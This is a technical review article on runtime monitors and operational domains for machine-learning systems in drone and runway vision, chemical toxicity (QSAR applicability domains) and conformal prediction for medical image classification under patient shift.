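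A system built by He, Schumann and colleagues uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. When its monitor detects degraded performance, the system switches to a recovery function, either a different network or a traditional controller. Finding people in a picture has no comparably simple backup method, so DLR's recovery function is the human pilot.

Engineers also have to decide whether the complex function may resume after a violation. Allowing it to resume could make a drone flying at almost exactly 50 m switch back and forth continually, but forbidding it means that one brief violation disables the detector for the rest of the flight.

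### What the twelve flights showed

All twelve flights followed the same waypoints. The team deliberately flew six of them outside at least one limit: one at 80 m, one at 10 m, two at 15 m/s and two with the camera tilted by 45°. For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens.

The flights produced 6,993 images. The team picked 587 at random and labelled them by hand, marking 684 objects for the detector to find. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area they covered. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that were correct, and recall is the share of people it found.

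| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.87 |

These figures show that the detector did much worse outside its limits. They are a weaker guide to how much the monitor would help in service, because the measured gain depends on how many out-of-range images the team produced. The two recall figures imply that at most about 60 percent of the labelled people were in images inside the ODD. If the true share was half, recall outside the ODD was about 0.15. In an ordinary service where only 5 percent of people appeared in images outside the ODD, the same monitor would then raise recall from about 0.83 to 0.87.

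The flights are also weak evidence of whether DLR put the limits in the right place. The planned altitudes included 40 m and 80 m with nothing between them, so a limit of 60 m might have worked as well as 50 m. The planned speeds were 5 and 15 m/s, and the camera was either vertical or tilted by 45°. Only the lower altitude limit had flights close to it on both sides.

Even inside the ODD, the detector missed 13 percent of the people, and a range check cannot catch those misses. Examining the same pad repeatedly while the drone hovers might help. But successive images show a person from almost the same angle against the same ground, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. The detector would therefore overlook the same person in three images running more often than about once in 450 tries, the rate if misses were independent. DLR measured recall per image, but assessing a landing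 system requires knowing how often it would miss someone during a whole approach.

The taped flight took place at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera vertical, so the range checks had nothing to detect. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also similar to those of the other flights. Only the edge share differed clearly. It was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold in between would have separated the two groups. However, the tape produced only one severe kind of blur, and it imitated only faulty equipment, which is one of several causes of covariate shift that Hodge and colleagues list. Others include weather worse than the designers expected and gaps in the data they collected.

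### Three monitors on runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a similar combination on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during a landing approach. They sort monitors by what each one examines:

- An ODD monitor checks stated operating conditions, usually with other sensors.
- An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data, without using the model.
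- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks at the model's internal values or its output for signs that this particular prediction is wrong.

Only the last type targets errors on familiar inputs, which even the perfect OOD detector simulated by Guérin and colleagues missed.

For the runway test, the ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within a standard approach cone, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the dataset had no weather information. The OOD monitor used the same four image properties as DLR's and rejected a picture if any one was extreme. The out-of-model-scope monitor recorded the range of internal values seen with correct detections in training and rejected predictions whose values fell outside that range.

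The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The researchers counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught, per 100 images | Errors missed | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
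|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they catch nearly half of the errors. But the monitors also reject 41 percent of all images. They caught 9.7 errors per 100 images, while rejecting the same share at random would have caught about 8. If a pilot saw only the accepted predictions, 17.7 percent of them would still be wrong, hardly better than the 20.2 percent without any monitor. The researchers consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

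The ODD monitor helped far less here than on the drone. One likely reason is that DLR flew the drone well beyond its limits, while a runway picture taken from just outside the approach cone can look almost the same as one taken from just inside it. Also, an ODD monitor is mainly meant to test whether the guarantee applies, not to catch errors.

The OOD monitor rejected 19 percent of the ordinary test images. If it had excluded only the lowest and highest 1 percent of values for each property, it would have rejected at most 8 percent of images like those in training. Many of the rejections may reflect the limited variety of the training images, which came from only 22 runways.

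In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. At the highest brightness setting, the OOD monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. With medium frosted-glass blur, it caught 6 errors per 100 images and missed 33. Under heavy noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught 5 errors per 100 images and missed 77. It depends on the network's internal values, which noise can also distort. The researchers recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove clearly degraded images, then using the out-of-model-scope monitor for finer judgments.

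### Looking for the features that a prediction needs

The internal values in that experiment had no obvious meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes checking for features an engineer could recognise, such as runway markings and edges.

The network in this study locates the four corners of a runway. It divides each picture into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. The researchers used an algorithm to find 512 basic patterns, of which only eight need to be combined to closely reproduce a patch's numbers. The pictures came from a flight simulator and three sources of satellite imagery. The researchers labelled a pattern "content" if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, and "style" if it was concentrated in some of them. The network's final step placed 82 percent of its weight on content patterns.

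The monitor records whether each pattern is active in a picture ($a_j = 1$) or not ($a_j = 0$) and computes a probability that the picture is within the model's scope:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\quad \beta_j \ge 0$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If no relevant pattern is active, $p$ is at most one half, and each active pattern can only raise it. The monitor therefore needs positive evidence before it accepts a picture. A version that used 34 of the 512 patterns reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning it gave a randomly chosen in-scope picture a higher score than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one 96 percent of the time.

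The out-of-scope pictures were easy to recognise, however, because the researchers made them by cropping all four runway corners out of the images. During a real approach, the more worrying case is a visible runway whose corners the network misplaces slightly, since an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean error was 4.4, so it does make such mistakes, but the experiment did not test whether the monitor catches them.

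The weight on content patterns is also weak evidence of quality. A second network, trained from scratch, had 80 percent of its weight on content despite a mean error of 7.4 pixels. The labels could also be misleading. If all four image sources show mostly clear skies, a pattern that responds to clear sky will count as content.

### Drawing the domain from recorded data

DLR's engineers chose simple limits by hand. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive an ODD from records of earlier operation. Separate limits on altitude and speed allow every combination within them, but the real domain may exclude some combinations, such as flying both low and fast.

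Their method places a small hill around every recorded situation, highest at the record itself. The height of hill $i$ at a new situation $x$ depends on $D_i$, the Mahalanobis distance from that record, and a second formula combines all the hills into one score:

$$\alpha_i(x) = e^{-D_i(x)^2/2}, \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The situation is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Records with close neighbours get wider hills, which join into a continuous region, and isolated records get narrow hills. If engineers know of situations that must stay outside the ODD, the program shrinks the hills that contribute most to those situations' scores until each score is low enough.

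To set the threshold, the researchers hold back some in-range records and choose what share of future in-range records they are willing to reject, such as 10 percent. This limit holds if the held-back and future records are exchangeable.

They tested the method on a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, whose true ODD they knew. For its vertical component, they used 622,110 recorded states and a million test points. With the 10 percent threshold, more than 99 percent of the accepted points were inside the ODD, but the method accepted only 59 percent of the points that were inside. For the horizontal component, it accepted 46 percent of the points inside. The method rejected far more than 10 percent of the points inside the ODD because the test points covered the whole ODD, including large areas with no recorded states, and so were not exchangeable with the records.

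The method at least tends to err on the side of caution. The researchers also tried the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the records. When they cut a forbidden region out of the vertical component's domain, the hull wrongly accepted 55 percent of the test points in that region. The new method accepted 4 percent, or 0.6 percent once they supplied examples of forbidden points.

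Christensen and colleagues stress that the result shows where data are plentiful, which may not be where the system is safe. If someone applied the method to all twelve drone flights without labelling the bad ones, the flight at 80 m would become part of the detector's ODD.

### What the European regulator asks for

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA asks applicants to build systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within the boundaries where the machine-learning component's performance is guaranteed, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution" (objective EXP-05). On the DLR drone, the altitude, speed and angle checks cover range, and the comparison of image properties with training data covers distribution. EXP-05 gives no figure for how often such a monitor may be wrong.

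Other objectives require monitoring the component's outputs and confidence, and keeping records that people can use to explain its behaviour afterwards. Users must also learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act. Where the remaining risk is too high, EASA expects an additional layer of protection, which runtime assurance could provide. DLR discussed selected objectives and did not attempt full compliance.

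The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is still turning it into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. A proposed third issue of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026.

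In a status paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) listed both documents as proposals and did not mention a second rule proposal among its recent work. It suggested that regulators ask each applicant what the boundaries of the intended operational domain are and "What should the system not be used for?" According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency was by then moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

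## Toxicity models that must state which chemicals they apply to

EASA is still drafting its rules, but European chemicals law already requires a check that a chemical falls within the range a model covers before the model's prediction can be accepted. The requirement applies to quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. A QSAR model describes each molecule by a list of numbers called descriptors, such as its weight or whether it contains a certain group of atoms.

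Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, a company may submit a model's prediction instead of a test result on four conditions. The model must be scientifically valid, the substance must fall within the model's applicability domain (the range of chemicals it applies to), the result must suit its regulatory purpose, and the documentation must be adequate. If a prediction doesn't meet these conditions, the company usually falls back on the laboratory test.

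The idea of a valid model comes from five principles that member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed in November 2004. According to OECD (2004), a model should come with:

1. a defined endpoint, meaning the property it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive accuracy
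5. an explanation of the mechanism, if possible

The OECD (2007) guidance illustrates the third principle with a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight. If the training compounds are ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, then pentanol is inside the domain because its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol and octanol are outside it because their weights fall below and above the training range. Most models have more descriptors and more varied chemicals, and the OECD doesn't prescribe a method for setting their boundaries. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, a 2025 survey of models for thyroid disruption, found no explicit domain for 32 of them, about 37 percent.

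### Boxes, hulls, neighbours and fragments

The simplest test accepts a compound if each of its descriptors lies between the lowest and highest values in the training set. These limits form a box, much of which may contain no training compounds. With two descriptors, if the training compounds filled a circle, 21 percent of the box around it would be empty. With five descriptors, if they filled a five-dimensional ball, 84 percent of the box would be empty.

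A convex hull cuts off the corners, but it can still enclose large gaps between groups of training compounds. It is also slow to compute when there are many descriptors.

Measuring a compound's distance to the nearest training compounds makes gaps in the middle of the training data easier to find. A common version averages the distance to the five nearest and rejects the compound if this average exceeds the 95th percentile for the training compounds. The result depends on how the chemist measures distance. The Tanimoto coefficient, a popular measure of similarity, divides the number of structural features that two molecules share by the number that at least one of them has. The OECD warns that two chemicals with a similarity of 0.8 under one list of features may not be similar under another.

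A fragment test cuts the new molecule into pieces and checks that each piece occurs somewhere in the training set. This catches an unfamiliar toxic group that a check on the ranges of weight and solubility would miss. It can fail when familiar pieces occur in a new arrangement. Simple esters and hydrocarbon chains with a halogen atom, such as chlorine, have only a mild, unspecific toxicity to aquatic animals. But if the halogen is on the carbon next to the ester's carbonyl group, the molecule reacts with proteins and other large biological molecules and is far more toxic. A test that looks for the ester and the halogen separately would accept this molecule.

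### Leverage

Leverage comes from linear regression and takes account of how the descriptors vary together. The leverage of a new compound and the customary warning value are

$$h = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x, \qquad h^{*} = \frac{3p}{n}$$

The matrix $X$ has one row for each of the $n$ training compounds, containing a 1 for the model's constant term and then the compound's descriptors. The vector $x$ holds the same entries for the new compound, and $p$ is the number of model parameters, one more than the number of descriptors. The training compounds have an average leverage of $p/n$, so the warning value is three times the average. Leverage rises with the square of the Mahalanobis distance that DLR used for its landing images.

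Suppose a model uses molecular weight and $\log K_{ow}$, a measure of how much more readily a compound dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. Its training set has twelve invented compounds, two at each whole value of $\log K_{ow}$ from 1 to 6. Weight increases with $\log K_{ow}$. At each value, one compound weighs 10 units more than $100 + 40\log K_{ow}$ and the other 10 units less, so the weights range from 130 to 350.

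To simplify the calculation, let $u$ be $\log K_{ow}$ minus its average of 3.5, and let $r$ be the difference between a compound's weight and the trend. Leverage stays the same if we use $u$ and $r$ as the descriptors, and $X^{\top}X$ then has only the diagonal entries 12, 35 and 1,200. The formula becomes

$$h = \frac{1}{12} + \frac{u^2}{35} + \frac{r^2}{1200}$$

With three parameters and twelve compounds, the warning value is $3 \times 3/12 = 0.75$.

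| New compound | $\log K_{ow}$ | Weight | Within both ranges | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 225 | Yes | 0.11 |
| B | 6 | 340 | Yes | 0.26 |
| C | 3 | 260 | Yes | 1.42 |

Compound C is close to average on both descriptors but too heavy for its solubility. At a $\log K_{ow}$ of 3, the box accepts any weight from 130 to 350, while the leverage test accepts only about 192 to 248. Compound B is at the edge of the training set but follows the trend, so it passes.

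If the linear relation held everywhere, the typical prediction error would be proportional to $\sqrt{1+h}$, and compound C's error would be only about 1.5 times compound A's. The greater danger is that the relation may not hold for compounds like C, and nothing in the training data could reveal this.

A compound can have low leverage and still be unlike anything in the training set. If the training set consisted of one cluster of light compounds and one of heavy compounds, the point halfway between them could have the lowest leverage even though no training compound is near it. A toxic group absent from the training set also has no effect on leverage unless a descriptor records it.

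The OECD guidance gives a real example of a model that predicts toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish, from $\log K_{ow}$ alone. Its two parameters and 86 training chemicals give a warning value of 0.07. Two of eight test chemicals exceeded this value, as did six of the training chemicals.

These old tests are still in use. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemists, includes eleven domain tests, among them the box, hull, nearest-neighbour and leverage tests. Developers can also combine tests. In *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, Alker, Tsiros and colleagues (2026) modelled how strongly PFAS, a family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals, activate a receptor involved in fat metabolism. They had measurements for 34 compounds and required any new compound to pass both the box and leverage tests. About 10 percent of more than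 10,000 PFAS passed both. *GenoITS*, a tool for predicting damage to genes, accepts a compound that passes any one of four tests. Requiring a compound to pass every test reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, while requiring only one does the reverse.

### Errors inside and outside the domain

A domain test is useful only if the model predicts worse outside the domain. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, checked this on two neural networks that predict how strongly a chemical builds up in living organisms. Each network used five descriptors and was trained on 378 compounds. They used one test set of 95 compounds, split off at random from the same collection as the training data, and another of 108 compounds from a different source.

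The table gives results for the first network. "Extra error" is the root-mean-square error of the rejected compounds minus that of the accepted ones, on a scale where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Domain test | Rejected, same source (of 95) | Extra error | Rejected, other source (of 108) | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | – | 2 | 1.80 |
| Convex hull | 22 | −0.05 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | −0.17 | 5 | 0.16 |
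| Five nearest neighbours (city-block distance) | 7 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.94 |
| Density of training compounds | 29 | 0.16 | 46 | 0.37 |

On compounds from the other source, the network made larger errors on the compounds that each test rejected. The nearest-neighbour test worked well. The figures imply that the network was typically wrong by a factor of about 5 on compounds this test accepted and about 40 on those it rejected. The box caught two very bad predictions but missed most of the others. On compounds from the same source, the tests helped little, and the network was slightly more accurate on the compounds that the hull and the Mahalanobis distance rejected. The second network was more accurate on the compounds that the Mahalanobis distance rejected in both test sets, though there were only five or six of these in each.

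Recent machine-learned models also tend to predict less accurately outside their domain, though the size of the drop varies widely. *ERβ-Score*, published in August 2026, predicts which compounds act on an oestrogen receptor. Its developers ensured that no test compound shared a core structure with a training compound, then used a five-nearest-neighbour test to decide which compounds were inside the model's domain. The AUROC was 0.87 for the 316 compounds inside the domain and 0.41, no better than guessing, for the 23 outside it. The drop is large, although 23 compounds give only a rough estimate.

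*Odor-Sight*, a neural network from the same month, predicts whether a molecule has odorant activity. It was wrong on 9.2 percent of compounds inside its domain (35 of 380) and 15 percent of those outside (6 of 40). A gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five if the domain made no difference. Most of the errors, 35 of 41, were on compounds inside the domain.

Accuracy may also decline gradually, with no clear boundary. *ToxLens* (Strømme, de Sá and Ascher, 2026) trained a neural network on eleven kinds of toxicity, keeping each cluster of similar molecules entirely in either the training or the test data. Averaging the predictions of five trained copies gave an AUROC of 0.83 on the whole test set. As test compounds became less similar to the training data, the network became worse at separating toxic from non-toxic ones and its probabilities became less accurate. The network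 also uses a form of conformal prediction to flag cases where the evidence cannot separate "toxic" from "non-toxic".

### Small changes with large effects

All these tests assume that similar molecules behave similarly. Chemists call a pair that breaks this rule an activity cliff. *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* describes two compounds that inhibit a blood-clotting protein. They differ by a single hydroxyl group (one oxygen and one hydrogen atom), yet one is almost a thousand times as potent. A nearest-neighbour test would accept either one if the other were in the training set.

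*GraphCliff* (2025) gives an example of such a pair distorting a prediction. A test compound took effect at a concentration of 4.1 nanomolar, while a training compound that differed at one carbon atom took effect at 127. Chemprop, a widely used neural network for molecules, predicted about 19 nanomolar for the test compound, shifted towards the weaker compound's value. A network designed to handle cliffs came within 5 percent of the true value. This is one hand-picked pair, but *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) describes two broader studies in which many kinds of model, including deep networks, were less accurate on compounds involved in cliffs.

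*The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) found that the number of cliffs in a single dataset varied about fiftyfold between reasonable ways of describing the molecules, at the same similarity cutoff. But describing molecules in more detail may not remove the cliffs, because a description that distinguishes the two members of one pair may make those of another look alike, and nobody can tell which differences will matter for a new chemical before someone measures it.

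### Judging a single prediction

The OECD accepts that a valid model can give an unacceptable prediction, even for a substance inside the model's domain. Its *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds four principles for individual predictions: the input must be correct, the substance must be within the domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must fit the regulatory purpose. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the reviewer should normally stop the assessment there. An exception might be when a test is technically impossible but the regulator still needs a number.

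To judge whether a prediction is reliable, the reviewer tries to reproduce it, looks at the model's overall accuracy, and checks whether the substance falls in a sparse part of the training data. The reviewer also considers how the chemical acts and what the body turns it into. Two further checks address the problem of cliffs.

A reviewer can estimate the model's local error by comparing its predictions with reliable measurements for similar substances, preferably ones outside the training set, since a model may fit its own training data too well. This will usually reveal a known activity cliff nearby, where a small change in structure causes a large change in toxicity. It won't reveal a new cliff, because the measured neighbours may all lie on the same side of it and have accurate predictions.

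The other is agreement between models. If two models each miss 20 percent of toxic substances and their errors are independent, both will miss the same substance 4 percent of the time. If they make the same errors, the figure stays at 20 percent. The OECD therefore gives more weight to agreement between models that differ in training data, technique or descriptors. An international guideline on impurities in medicines requires one model built on expert rules and one built on statistics. Even so, *Establishment of an Integrated Model for Predicting Compound Mutagenicity* (2025) reports that three models all labelled the same mutagen (a chemical that damages genes) harmless. Two of the models used different descriptors and the third combined the two approaches, but all three used the same dataset. The researchers had identified the compound as an activity cliff.

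The reviewer rates the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high, then gives an overall rating. High uncertainty normally leads to rejection. The OECD's second edition, published in 2024, added a reporting format for results that combine several predictions.

In practice, regulators treat the domain boundary as one piece of evidence among several. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which reviews submissions under REACH, explained its approach in *OECD QSAR Assessment Framework in REACH dossier evaluation* (2024), a set of answers to companies. A substance slightly outside one descriptor range can still pass if the model predicts very similar substances well and reviewers find no other problem. To choose those substances, reviewers ask whether the comparison makes sense for the property being predicted, rather than relying on a similarity score. ECHA usually rejects predictions from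 a Danish database that marks each one only as inside or outside the domain, because reviewers cannot check the reason. It applies the same requirements to machine-learned models and has accepted some of their predictions.

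## Statistical guarantees for medical image classifiers when the patients change

A toxicologist checks whether a model applies to a chemical before relying on its prediction. Conformal prediction, which ToxLens uses to flag doubtful cases, instead builds the uncertainty into the prediction. It turns a model's output into a set of answers that includes the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. For example, a skin lesion classifier might return "melanoma or nevus" (a mole), where an ordinary classifier would name only one.

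*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) credits Vladimir Vovk and colleagues with pioneering conformal prediction in the 1990s. The method's guarantee holds for any classifier, however poor, but only if new patients are exchangeable with the patients whose cases set the threshold. A different scanner, a different clinic or a change in how common each disease is can violate that condition.

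### Building a set of diagnoses

The usual version is split conformal prediction. A hospital starts with a trained classifier and $n$ labelled calibration cases that played no part in the training. It also chooses an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1 for 90 percent coverage. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score every calibration case. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the classifier did badly.
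2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one whose rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. This score is the threshold $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were correct, and return every diagnosis whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.85. The set then contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives a patient 60 percent for nevus, 25 percent for melanoma and less than 15 percent for everything else, the set is "nevus or melanoma". If it gives seven conditions an equal probability of about 14 percent each, the set is empty.

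With very few cases, the rank can exceed $n$. For example, eight cases and a 90 percent target give a rank of 9, but there are only eight scores. The threshold is then infinite, and every patient gets the set of all diagnoses.

The proof of coverage needs only a count of ranks. Take the 99 calibration patients and one new patient, and suppose that no two scores are equal. If the 100 patients are exchangeable, shuffling them changes no probabilities, so the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct diagnosis exactly when the new patient's score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when it is among the 90 lowest of all 100 scores, which has a probability of 90 in 100. In general,

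$$P(\text{set contains the correct diagnosis}) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) adds the matching upper limit: without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise it further.

The proof does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. A bad classifier gives the correct diagnoses high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. But the hospital must finalize the classifier before it looks at the calibration cases. If it uses those cases to pick the better of two classifiers, the proof no longer applies.

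### One calibration can be unlucky

The 90 percent in the proof is an average over new patients and also over possible calibration samples. A hospital normally calibrates once and then keeps its threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show how much the resulting coverage varies if the cases are independent draws from one distribution. With continuous scores and a whole-number rank, it follows a beta distribution with mean $1-\alpha$ and standard deviation

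$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{101}} \approx 0.03$$

for 99 cases. The hospital's actual coverage will therefore usually lie between about 87 and 93 percent, and about 6 percent of calibrations would leave it below 85. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point.

A hospital that wants more certainty can use a stricter threshold, which makes the sets larger. With 99 cases, using the 94th smallest score as the threshold would give at least 90 percent coverage in about 94 of 100 calibrations. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that a large sample resembles future patients.

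### An average over patients

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, describe a hypothetical skin clinic where 95 percent of patients are white and 5 percent are black. If coverage is 92 percent for white patients and 62 percent for black patients, the average is 90.5 percent, so the clinic meets its 90 percent target. A clinic can also meet its target when a common harmless condition has more coverage than it needs and a rare dangerous one has too little.

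A guarantee for each individual patient would be much more useful, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can provide one for every possible distribution and stay informative. When inputs vary continuously, as images practically do, a method with such a guarantee would have to include any given diagnosis, right or wrong, at least 90 percent of the time. With seven skin conditions, the average set would contain at least 6.3 of them. The sets must be this large because no calibration patient had exactly the new patient's image, so the data cannot rule out an unexpected diagnosis for it.

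Conformal prediction's average guarantee also doesn't control the error rate among patients who receive a single diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues criticise studies that keep only the single-diagnosis sets to raise accuracy. These sets are often more accurate, but only because the classifier is more confident about them.

### Coverage at unfamiliar clinics

Mehrtens and colleagues tested the method on two collections of medical images. CAMELYON17 consists of 50 microscope slides from five clinics, with the tumour regions marked. The researchers cut the slides into small square images, trained networks on images from three of the clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 further images. HAM10K contains pictures of seven skin conditions, and they used 500 images for calibration. They trained five networks for each collection and repeated each calibration with ten random samples.

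Average coverage met the target in both collections when the test images came from the same source as the training images, but missed it on images from the two clinics that were not in the training data. The researchers then changed only the proportions of the two classes, by resampling tissue images from the original source, and coverage missed the target again.

In the skin images, nevi had more coverage than the target, while melanoma and the other five classes had less. If melanoma becomes more common among the patients, average coverage moves towards melanoma's lower level.

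In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) show how large the losses can be for networks that sort retinal photographs into five grades of diabetic eye damage. They calibrated on 366 images from the APTOS collection, and coverage on other APTOS images was close to the target. They then tested on two outside collections, IDRiD and Messidor-2.

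The researchers compared several scoring methods. The adaptive method adds grades in order of probability. The ordinal method starts from the most likely grade and adds only neighbouring ones, so it can't return "mild or severe" without "moderate". The Messidor-2 rows and the IDRiD row come from different networks.

| Test images | Target | Adaptive sets | Ordinal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messidor-2, all grades | 90% | 63.2% | 67.6% |
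| Messidor-2, all grades | 95% | 71.4% | 74.1% |
| IDRiD, severe grade only | 95% | 75.0% | 94.5% |

On IDRiD, the adaptive sets contained an average of 2.89 of the five grades and still missed a quarter of the severe cases. The ordinal sets caught most of those cases with only a slightly larger average size of 3.03 grades. This improvement comes from a better way of ordering the grades and is not guaranteed to hold at another clinic. On Messidor-2, the same method remained more than 20 points below both targets.

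A small prediction set does not show that a patient is inside the range the guarantee covers. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease from patient records. Coverage fell from 97 percent to between 22 and 25 percent on patients from a different hospital. Two of the models returned sets containing a single answer for at least 99 percent of those patients, and that answer was wrong for about three in four. The study recommends using coverage to detect such failures, but a hospital can't measure coverage without the correct diagnoses, which may arrive late or never.

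Valid coverage can be of little use when there are only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a method could reach 90 percent coverage by giving 80 percent of patients one correct answer, 10 percent one wrong answer and 10 percent both answers. It could also give both answers to 90 percent of patients and one wrong answer to the rest. Conformal prediction doesn't determine which of these the clinician gets. On familiar data, the networks' single best answer for the tissue images was correct 97.6 percent of the time, so giving that answer alone was enough to meet a 90 percent target.

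### Recalibrating on the new patients

Every repair for a change in patients needs additional data and adds an assumption. The table lists the main ones.

| Repair | What the hospital needs | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | Labelled cases from the new source | Later patients are exchangeable with these cases |
| Separate thresholds | Enough labelled cases in every group | Patients within each group stay exchangeable |
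| Weight by type of patient | How much more common each type has become | Patients with the same input have the same chances of each diagnosis |
| Weight by disease | How common each disease now is | Each disease still looks the same |
| Optimal transport | Unlabelled images from the new source | Rough limits on the unknown scores are tight enough to guide the weights |

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend recalibrating for every new setting. When they did this with 1,000 images from the two unfamiliar clinics, coverage returned to the target. But all the images in this collection came from only 50 slides. If the calibration and test images shared slides, the result shows that coverage recovers on more tissue from the same patients, which is easier than recovering it on new patients.

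*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a similar recovery with blood cells. The researchers recalibrated on half of 2,000 images from an outside collection and tested on the other half. Coverage was 90.2 percent for a 90 percent target and 94.6 percent for a 95 percent target, and the shortfall in the second is well within chance. As a fallback, the researchers suggest that a pathologist review any cell whose prediction set is empty or contains several types.

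Each new source requires 1,000 expert labels. Mehrtens and colleagues call this potentially a very large burden and note that some would rather use such labels to improve the classifier.

### A threshold for each group

Group-wise calibration deals with uneven coverage by running the procedure separately for each group, such as each sex or skin type. Coverage then averages at least 90 percent within each group. The groups can also be diseases. The hospital doesn't know a new patient's disease, so the program compares each candidate diagnosis with the threshold for that disease.

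The weak point is the number of cases. Severe damage makes up about 5 percent of the APTOS training images, so a calibration set of 366 would contain about 19 severe cases. For a 95 percent target, the threshold would be the score of rank $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, which is the highest score. With 18 cases, no score would have that rank, and the program would have to include "severe" in every patient's set. Even with 19, the coverage for severe cases would vary between calibrations with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points. The shortage is worse for groups defined by several attributes at once, such as disease, sex and skin colour.

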